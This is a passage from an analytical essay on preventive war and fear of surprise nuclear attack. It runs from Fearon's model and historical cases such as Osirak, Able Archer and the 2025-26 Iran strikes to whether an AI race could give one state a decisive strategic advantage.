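A costlier war eventually reverses the result. If war costs 3 or more, the declining state has nothing to gain by fighting next year, when a 30 per cent chance of victory is worth only 3. Its rival can then take the whole prize from next year on, so waiting is worth just this year's 1. Fighting now is worth 8 minus the cost of the war, so it stops paying once the cost reaches 7. (Fearon's published formula gives 43 for these figures, because it sets no upper limit on the rising state's demands. With the limit that nobody can take more than the whole prize, the answer is 7.)

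Losses of 7 are very high when the prize is worth 10, and strong states rarely expect to lose that much in a conventional war against a weaker one. Nuclear retaliation could easily do more damage. Suppose it would add losses of 100 to the 1 expected from an ordinary war. A 6 per cent chance of retaliation would then raise the attacker's expected losses to 7 and cancel the gain from attacking. On these numbers, a country with only a few bombs can discourage a preventive attack well before it has a secure second-strike capability, as long as the attacker cannot be confident of finding them all. The danger of a preventive attack is therefore greatest before the first bomb is ready.

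A rising state can see this danger too, and in principle it can avoid an attack by limiting its own growth. Fearon finds something like this in the old European practice of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some as well. A country seems unlikely to slow its economy to avoid an attack, but it could much more easily decline to build a bomb.

### Attacking on suspicion

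Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, start from that difference and argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. If a rival could see the investment as soon as it began, its threat to attack would be enough to prevent both the weapon and the war. In the worked example above, a rising state that expected an attack would do better to leave the odds at 80 to 20.

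A state that can hide its nuclear weapons program may hope to finish a weapon before its rival finds out, because attacking it after that would be too dangerous. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence that a program exists.

An invented example illustrates how often such attacks would be mistaken. Suppose an attack is sure to work and does the attacker 10 units of harm, while a rival's bomb would do it 100. The attacker should then strike if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the rival is secretly building a bomb. The rival wants a bomb but would rather go without than be attacked. If it never built one, the other side would never attack, which would make building safe, but if it always built one, the other side would always attack. The only stable outcome is that the rival builds 10 per cent of the time and the other side attacks some of the time. Because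 the other side can't tell when the rival is building, nine in ten of its attacks hit a country that isn't building a bomb.

Suppose that attacks work only half the time. An attack is then worthwhile only if the attacker sees at least a 20 per cent chance that its rival is arming, and the share of mistaken attacks falls to eight in ten. Debs and Monteiro reach the same odd conclusion, that more effective preventive wars are more likely to target states that are not arming. These proportions assume that the attacker has no information about whether its rival is arming, which is rarely true. Even so, a government confident of an easy victory needs less evidence to justify a war.

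Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left alone, would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. President Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that month that the country could not wait for a smoking gun "that could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to revive it once sanctions ended, and had let others suspect he still had banned weapons, partly to deter Iran.

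Much of this fits the theory. A very strong state attacked a weak one on ambiguous evidence, expected to win easily, and was wrong. The events of the last few months before the invasion fit less well. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that they had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. If suspicion was the cause, that report should have weakened the case for war, but the invasion began two weeks later.

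Officials in Washington had some reason to distrust the inspectors, who had missed most of Iraq's secret programme before 1991. But many officials also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, said a few months later that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. The Iraq war shows that an attack of the kind Debs and Monteiro describe can happen. It is weaker evidence that suspicion causes such attacks, because a government with other motives would also have found the suspicion useful.

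### American debates about attacking the Soviet Union

If the model is right, the United States should have been tempted to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. It had a nuclear monopoly that it expected to lose, and it distrusted Stalin. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988) that such thinking was surprisingly common among American officials and officers in the early nuclear age.

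General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any that tried. But he thought the Soviet Union might need fifteen or twenty years to build a bomb, and that forecast gave the United States no reason to hurry. The American stockpile also held only about nine bombs in mid-1946.

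By 1949 the United States had well over a hundred atomic bombs, and the Air Force had a plan to drop 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. In May of that year, a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or do much to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. The United States could therefore expect to lose the allies that a preventive war was supposed to protect.

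The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, made the question of preventive attack more urgent. NSC 68, a policy paper that officials prepared for Truman in April 1950, considered such an attack and rejected it on military and moral grounds. Some officials still argued for one in public. In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, proposed that Americans become "aggressors for peace". A week or so later, Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

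American officials considered preventive war again after the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953. A few weeks later, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to stay ready for nuclear war indefinitely, it would have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start one "at the most propitious moment". His reasoning resembles Powell's comparison between one war and the endless cost of deterrence. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet threat grew worse.

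Eisenhower decided against preventive war. That June he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left the territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed such a war, and that winter official policy ruled it out.

Historians disagree about how much moral objections kept the United States from launching a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), thinks they mattered a lot. This is hard to test because an attack would also have been imprudent at nearly every stage. While the Soviet Union had no bomb, the United States had too few to win a war quickly. Once the United States had enough, Soviet bombers could reach London and, before long, New York.

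### China in 1963 and 1964

The case for attacking China's nuclear programme looked stronger. China had no nuclear weapons, it had fought American troops in Korea, and Mao Zedong spoke of nuclear war with alarming calm. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous. "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to show that American officials considered covert action, air strikes and joint action with the Soviet Union, which by then had quarrelled bitterly with China.

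In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. The question of whether to act remained open under President Johnson until the autumn of 1964.

Robert Johnson, an official on the State Department's policy planning staff, made the main case against an attack. He accepted that China would get the bomb but argued that this would change rather little, because China would be far too weak to use a few bombs against the United States or its allies without inviting its own destruction. American bombers might also miss some of the facilities, and China could rebuild the ones they destroyed. The Oppenheimer committee had reasoned similarly in 1949 when it denied that a Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs would be intolerable. In the terms of the worked example,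 Johnson thought the shift in power was too small to meet the condition for war.

On 15 September 1964 the president's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see a Chinese test than attack without provocation. They also agreed to sound out Moscow again. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, did so ten days later, but the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

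The bomb contained uranium-235, which surprised American analysts. They had expected plutonium, and because it was apparently in short supply, they had concluded that a test before the end of the year was unlikely. An attack based on their understanding of the programme might therefore have hit the wrong plant.

The Chinese arsenal stayed small for half a century, so Robert Johnson's judgement has held up well. A supporter of an attack could cite the build-up of the 2020s as the danger they had feared. But a government that discounts the future as steeply as the states in the example would give a loss sixty years away less than 1/500 as much weight as the same loss today.

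### When governments attack nuclear programmes

These two debates are among the cases that Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected for "Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" (2010). They looked for every time between 1941 and 2000 that a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They then compared pairs of countries year by year to see how the pairs in which this happened differed from the many more in which it didn't.

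Governments were more likely to attack a country's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if they had recently fought that country, if its regime was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. These findings suggest that who is building the bomb matters at least as much as the bomb itself. No government seems to have planned air strikes on Sweden, for example, which ran a serious weapons programme in the 1950s. This fits poorly with the simplest form of the commitment problem, in which a shift in power is enough to cause war whatever the rival's character. It fits better if the states must also have something worth fighting over, since Sweden and the United States had little to fight about.

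Fuhrmann and Kreps also inferred that governments will accept serious consequences to stop a threatening country from getting the bomb. This may not contradict the American debates, in which the consequences weighed heavily, because the study counts serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks. A government that weighed the consequences and decided against attacking still counts as a case. The study also cannot show how governments respond to the prospect of nuclear retaliation, because it covers only countries without nuclear weapons.

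Most attacks on nuclear programmes took place during wars that had already begun. British and Norwegian saboteurs, and later American bombers, attacked the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway to hinder the German programme. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. Attacks on a country the attacker was not already fighting were very rare before 2000, and Israel's raid on Osirak is the best-known example.

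### Osirak and Iraq's secret programme

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor outside Baghdad, which France had supplied. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium. He also wanted to act before it started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Begin declared that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against it.

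Using interviews with Iraqi scientists and other Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that before the 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. French technicians and international inspectors would have made it difficult to divert plutonium from the reactor unnoticed. Her findings challenged the view, widely held for years, that the raid was a clear success.

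The raid gave Iraqi leaders a reason to commit to building nuclear weapons. In September 1981 Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret uranium enrichment effort. Enrichment needed no foreign reactor and was easier to hide. By a widely repeated estimate, the nuclear workforce grew from about 400 to 7,000. The new route was harder and slower, and the programme was badly run, but Braut-Hegghammer concludes that by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

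Defenders of the raid can reasonably reply that it did not create Saddam's nuclear ambition. Hal Brands and David Palkki studied captured Iraqi records for "Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb" (2011) and found that by the late 1970s he was already telling colleagues he wanted a nuclear weapon. He thought it would deter Israel from using its own while Arab armies fought a long conventional war. The raid took away a reactor that Iraq might have exploited once it had the know-how, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary in 1991, thanked the Israeli commander of the raid for making the Gulf War easier.

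The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the raid probably made Saddam more determined to get a bomb but left him with a harder way to build one. Whether the raid counts as a success depends on the 1991 war, which wrecked the secret programme and let inspectors find what remained. Saddam provoked that war by invading Kuwait, and Begin could not have counted on it in 1981. Without the invasion, the raid might now be the standard example of a preventive attack that backfired.

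Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in September 2007 turned out better for the attacker. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, cleared the ruins and apparently never tried to replace it. Within four years the country was in a civil war, so here too later events make it hard to say how much the attack achieved.

### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined on 22 June. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had taken new steps towards a weapon and could have one within a year, perhaps within months. According to NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025), Israel said repeatedly that its goal was to prevent Iran from being *able* to make a nuclear weapon. That aim is preventive because it does not depend on Iran having decided to build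 a bomb.

American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2025 annual threat assessment that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003 (quoted in Tollast, *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb*, 2025). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said during the June war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. But the agency had also reported that Iran held a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent that weapons usually require. The latest figure for that stock is 440.9 kilograms, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

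Both sides of the argument over Iran had evidence. Iran's intentions suggested that it had no weapons programme, but its capabilities suggested that it could have a bomb soon after choosing to build one. Before the attack, American analysts thought this would take about three to six months, and afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year (Slattery, Landay and Banco, Reuters, May 2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but no inspector has been able to confirm what happened to the uranium.

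The estimated gain of roughly six months applies to the time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so, and Iran need not make that decision. If its leaders had started a successful crash programme in July 2025, on this estimate they would have had a weapon by the summer of 2026.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei and other senior officials on the first day. The stated reasons varied. Trump and other officials spoke of both setting back a nuclear weapons programme and preempting an Iranian missile attack (Fortune, 2026). Vice President JD Vance wrote that the goal was to ensure Iran never obtained a nuclear weapon. Trump had also called Iran an "imminent threat", a phrase used to justify preemption.

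American intelligence chiefs gave Congress conflicting accounts of whether Iran had been rebuilding after the 2025 strikes. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, said in written testimony in March that Iran had made no effort to restore enrichment since the strikes (Hall and Schneid, 2026). At the hearing, she said Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild (Al-Monitor, 2026). John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said Iran was continuing its nuclear and missile development (Jewish Insider, 2026). Neither official described a bomb that was nearly ready.

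Two months of war did not change the estimate of nine months to a year. Slattery and colleagues attribute this partly to American aircraft mostly striking conventional military targets, although Israel hit several nuclear sites. They also say that few nuclear targets remained that bombs could destroy, because much of the uranium is probably too deep underground. Officials considered sending ground troops to seize it.

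Some people think the estimate understates the damage. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that Iran would now find it harder to defend its sites if it rushed to build a bomb. David Albright, a former inspector, pointed to Israel's killing of nuclear scientists, arguing that bombs can destroy practical know-how even though they can't destroy knowledge.

These gains came with setbacks that the attackers did not fully control. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The memorandum that ended the war in June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The follow-up talks had stalled by autumn. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that Vance blamed the war for Republican losses in the November elections,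 and that Trump said the United States did not need a deal.

In mid-November the IAEA still could not say where the enriched uranium was. It was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It has seen vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran stores some of the uranium, and has asked to check the stock.

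Debs and Monteiro trace the danger of a mistaken attack to investments that a rival cannot see, and the two campaigns have made Iran's programme much harder to see. Before June 2025, inspectors could measure the stockpile regularly, so they had a good chance of noticing if Iran began to turn it into bombs. Now, observers who see a truck at a tunnel entrance may not know whether it is moving uranium to a secret plant or delivering cement. The strikes also killed the leader who, according to the American assessment, had held back from ordering a weapon, and outsiders know little about what his successors want.

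*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the agency's November meeting. Iran replies that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again. Iran may be hiding something, but even if it had no plans for a bomb, it would have reason to worry that disclosing exactly where its uranium is would give an attacker a list of targets. So far, nobody has offered Iran a promise not to attack that it has much reason to believe.

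## Fear of a surprise nuclear attack

The United States and Israel could bomb Iran without risking nuclear retaliation. A preventive attack on a country that already has nuclear weapons is much harder to justify, but fear of each other can still lead two nuclear powers to war. In a crisis, each may be tempted to attack preemptively, even if neither wants a war.

### Schelling's reciprocal fear

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), compared the fear of a surprise attack to meeting an armed burglar. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but either may shoot because he expects the other to shoot first out of the same fear. In the military version, a government tries to guess what its rival thinks it will do, and ends up reasoning "so he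 thinks we shall; so he will; so we must".

Schelling found this harder to explain than it looks. If both sides prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack, as in the coordination game, neither has a basic reason to attack, so it isn't obvious what would start the chain. He wanted to know whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still end up at war because of that predicament.

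Each side must decide whether to strike first or wait. Suppose that a state loses *F* if it strikes first, because some of the rival's weapons will survive and hit back, a larger amount *S* if it is struck first, and nothing if neither side attacks. Striking first brings a loss of *F* whether or not the rival planned to attack, while waiting brings an expected loss of *pS*, where *p* is the chance that the rival will attack. Striking therefore gives the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. If *S* is 100 and *F* is 50, a state strikes when it thinks an attack is more than 50 per cent likely. If *F* rises to 95, it strikes only when it is more than 95 per cent sure.

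Few governments would put the risk at 50 per cent at the start of a crisis, but a smaller fear can grow. Schelling notes in *The strategy of conflict* (1960), which reprints the essay, that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. On a fixed budget, reducing one error generally increases the other. A government that becomes more worried about missing an attack will therefore accept more false alarms. This makes it more likely to strike by mistake, which gives its rival more reason to fear an attack too.

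Suppose each side in a crisis has a 5 per cent chance of striking by mistake even if it feels safe, and its chance of striking rises by half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees from the other. The rival's 5 per cent adds 2.5 points, the rival's extra 2.5 points add another 1.25, and so on until both sides reach 10 per cent. If the chance rises by nine tenths of a point instead, both reach 50 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as in Richardson's arms race model. At 50 per cent, any further suspicion would lead a state with an *F* of 50 to strike deliberately, while a state with an *F* of 95 would still wait.

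### Forces that can survive a first strike

A state's *F* depends mainly on how many of its *rival's* weapons would survive a first strike. If almost none would, *F* is low and the temptation to strike is strong. If the rival keeps enough missiles safely at sea, the attacker faces ruin whether or not it goes first, so *F* is close to *S*. A government therefore has some reason to want its rival's forces to be secure, because a rival that can withstand an attack has less reason to launch one in a panic. A new technology that could find hidden forces, as some people expect AI to do, might therefore make both sides less safe.

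In the late 1950s, many people in the West assumed that simply having nuclear weapons was enough to deter an attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which Foreign Affairs published in January 1959, argued that deterrence was much harder than that. A retaliatory force had to:

- operate reliably in peacetime at a cost the country could afford;
- survive the first blow;
- receive the order to retaliate;
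- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- get past the enemy's defences; and
- destroy its targets despite any shelters.

Losses at each stage compound. Suppose a country has 500 bombers and a fifth survive a surprise attack. If four fifths of the survivors receive the order, four fifths of those have enough fuel, and half of those with enough fuel get through the defences, only 32 reach their targets.

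Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 summary of the argument, concluded that American deterrent strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". Putting more bombers on the same vulnerable bases would have been a poor way to achieve this, because it would have added a good deal to an American first strike but little to American retaliation. For Soviet planners, *S* would have risen much more than *F*, giving them more reason to strike early in a crisis.

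Larger numbers can help if the attacker has to hit each weapon separately. Schelling, in *The strategy of conflict*, supposed that a country needed 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately and that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying its target:

| Missiles the defender has | Missiles needed to reduce it to 100 | Shots at each target |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 |
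| 800 | 2,400 | 3 |

If a treaty allowed each side 200 missiles, either could just about disarm the other by firing all its missiles. If it allowed 800 each, neither would have nearly enough to do so. The higher limit is therefore safer, contrary to what most supporters of disarmament would expect. But this is true only if each missile carries one warhead. If each carries three, a side's 800 missiles carry 2,400 warheads, exactly the number needed to disarm the other side.

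The *F*/*S* rule also makes the choice look more urgent than it usually is, because it leaves out the option of waiting a few minutes to learn more. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that forces able to survive an attack, which make such waiting possible, were the best protection against a war started by an accident, a false alarm or deliberate mischief.

### Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, but many were vulnerable. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the White House, described the weaknesses. Soviet bombers needed hours or even days to get ready. Only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were at sea, and an American spy ring had told Moscow how well the US Navy could track them. Missiles in silos could be launched within minutes,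 but only if one or more of the top political leaders gave the order. The leaders might have ten minutes to decide, and three successive leaders were old and ill.

American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about 1,500 warheads, a quarter of the 6,100 they needed for their wartime objectives. But McNamara had calculated that 400 warheads could kill a third of the Soviet population, and an American president would have had to expect destruction on at least that scale if someone in Moscow survived to order retaliation. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff and one of the most openly alarmed officials, wrote in September 1983 that only "suicides" would gamble on a first strike. He was partly warning Washington, but he was also right about how destructive retaliation could be.

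In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB made detecting such an attack its highest priority, although the United States was not preparing one. The effort was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

The KGB's lists of possible signs of a coming attack included unusually full government car parks, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums moving their collections to safety. Most of these also happen in peacetime. If a blood drive is about as likely in a quiet year as before a war, a report of one should hardly change the estimated risk of war. Officers who collect hundreds of such reports and little contrary evidence may still come to believe that the danger is growing.

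The reporting rules made this worse. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had learned nothing new. According to the board, the London officers who worked on RYAN did not believe an attack was coming. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken, and they suspected that their own alarmist reports were partly to blame. Still, they kept sending whatever they could find. In March 1984 Moscow praised the station for a report about a local campaign for blood donors. That month London also sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable. Headquarters received such items without sources or context, so it could easily take them as confirmation of its fears.

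It is less clear whether any of this frightened the Soviet leadership. The board gave much attention to a KGB computer model that compared Soviet and American power using 40,000 weighted items. The model rated the Soviet Union as safe at 60 per cent of American strength and in serious danger below 40 per cent. By 1984 the Soviet figure had reportedly fallen to 45 per cent, but the board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the model.

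The historian Simon Miles used East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) to argue that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB ran it from a research institute and did not finish the list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". The London examples date from the spring of 1984, so they cannot explain what Moscow believed in the autumn of 1983.

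Miles also quotes Andropov telling the head of the Stasi, the East German secret police, in July 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". Andropov said it wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. He had given the KGB a different warning less than two months earlier. His July remark is closer to Fearon's model, in which a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. Moving missiles to safer places does less to relieve that fear than it does to relieve the fear of a surprise attack.

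### Able Archer 83

By November 1983, relations between Washington and Moscow were at their worst in about twenty years. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. American Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and Soviet planners wrongly believed they could reach Moscow. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. This time it used a new message format and moved imaginary forces through each stage of alert.

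Soviet forces responded with measures that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board said had previously occurred only in real crises. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Commanders suspended all flights except reconnaissance from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of this and advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response, which corresponds to setting the reaction to the other side's fear at zero in the numerical example above.

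The board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It believed that some Soviet leaders sincerely feared a first strike, though it admitted that the depth of their concern over the exercise was hard to gauge. It also noted that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. The National Security Archive (2015) announced that the war scare "was real" when it published the declassified review.

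Miles disagrees and traces most of the story that Able Archer nearly caused a war to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November, but nobody has found it in the archives. East German officers knew the exercise's script beforehand, and a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo, which had held an emergency meeting about the airliner, discussed only domestic matters when it met on 15 November. Several senior Soviet officers later said nobody had expected an attack. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, likewise concludes that RYAN was not operational and that there was no nuclear crisis.

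Miles is persuasive about the top leadership. If Andropov and the Politburo had thought a nuclear attack was likely that week, some trace of it should have turned up in the memoirs or the available minutes. His account of the military alert is less convincing. He attributes it to a Soviet national holiday and ordinary signalling, and argues that it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons. But according to the board, the flight ban lasted until 10 November. Retired generals also have reasons to deny that they panicked, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed. Some commanders probably took precautions against an attack that their leaders did not expect.

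One of the board's criticisms holds up even if Miles is right. In 1984 American intelligence agencies told President Reagan they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the agencies should have set out the main possibilities, with a rough probability for each and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. An analyst who put the chance of real Soviet fear at only 20 per cent might still have advised making the next exercise less alarming, because this was a small precaution and wrongly dismissing the fear could have been disastrous.

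The Soviet military tried to make its forces less vulnerable by putting more of them on mobile platforms and preparing submarines to launch faster. The board expected mobile platforms to hold 75 per cent of the strategic force by the late 1990s, up from 25 per cent in 1979. Submarines on duty needed four hours to launch before 1980, but only 20 minutes by the mid-1980s. Mobile forces give leaders more time to check a warning, but a faster launch also makes it easier to act on a false one.

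### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

Officers have more reason to trust an alarm if they already thought an attack was likely. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a crisis has raised the chance of an attack that day to 5 per cent, the same alarm is 98 per cent likely to be real.

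On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after the loss of the Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite system reported missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once. Miles takes their calm as evidence that they did not expect an attack. That inference is reasonable, but it would be stronger if Soviet officers had trusted the system, which was only about a year old.

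The false American alarm of 9 November 1979 looked even more convincing. Early that morning, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. Missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The president's airborne command post took off without him. UPI (2019) recounts that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained to President Carter. He had reason to, because Soviet officers could have mistaken the American alert for preparation for a real attack.

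The missiles came from a training tape that a technician had put into a working NORAD computer by mistake, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The network then passed the simulated attack on to other command posts. Officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. They contacted the radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and within about six minutes the satellite data had failed to confirm an attack either. The tape had not affected these separate sensors. The United States also had missile submarines at sea that could have retaliated if the warning had been true, so it could wait for those checks without losing the ability to respond.

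## Whether advanced AI creates the same fear

American officers could wait for confirmation in November 1979 because Soviet forces could not find all of the American missile submarines. Some strategists think advanced AI might be able to find such submarines. They also think the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcomes on all other states and keep that position. A government that believed a rival could gain such a lead would have more to fear than Truman did from a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

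The fear rests on four claims:

1. A small lead in AI grows into a large one.
2. The leader can turn that lead into military power.
3. That power defeats nuclear retaliation before the rival catches up.
4. The leader would use it.

If each of the four claims has an even chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 6 per cent. In the earlier example based on Baliga and Sjöström's model, a 9 per cent risk of facing an armed rival was enough to make a reluctant government arm. Permanent subjection is a worse loss than the one in that example, so a smaller risk could be enough. Critics of the fear therefore have to show more than that the four claims are unlikely to all be true.

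### How a small lead might grow

A lead could grow if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. If the process kept accelerating, the result would be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

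Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leader's research speeds up tenfold. By the time the rival reaches the same point and speeds up too, its systems are five years of ordinary progress behind the leader's. If the leader's progress then stalls, perhaps because experiments take time or chips run short, the rival catches up six months later. The leader's advantage may therefore be large but brief.

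Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of a tenfold speed-up. They also cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are forecasts about something without precedent, so they show little more than that some experts take the idea seriously.

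A rival can reduce a growing lead by copying the leader's work. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from the research organisation RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, argues in the same collection that AI companies are far from able to stop a capable state from stealing their models. If theft cut the rival's lag from six months to two, the leader's advantage in the example would shrink from five years of progress to twenty months.

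*From Technological Change to Global Governance*, by the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026), describes a narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, came fourth overall in an independent comparison of 189 models. But a country that steals or matches a model still needs chips to run it, and Brundage expects the supply of chips to be the main limit on countries behind the United States. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, although definitions of a data centre vary. If millions of AI systems can do research at once, the number of chips a country has may matter more than a few months' lead in model quality.

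### From better AI to military power

Even a large lead in AI gives a country no military advantage until people build or operate something with it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so a country that alone possessed it might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. James Fearon, the theorist of the commitment problem, is more doubtful. He points out that if an AI designed a superb drone swarm, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of production details and train units to use it, and they would disagree along the way. AI-run factories would shorten the process, but people would have to build those factories first.

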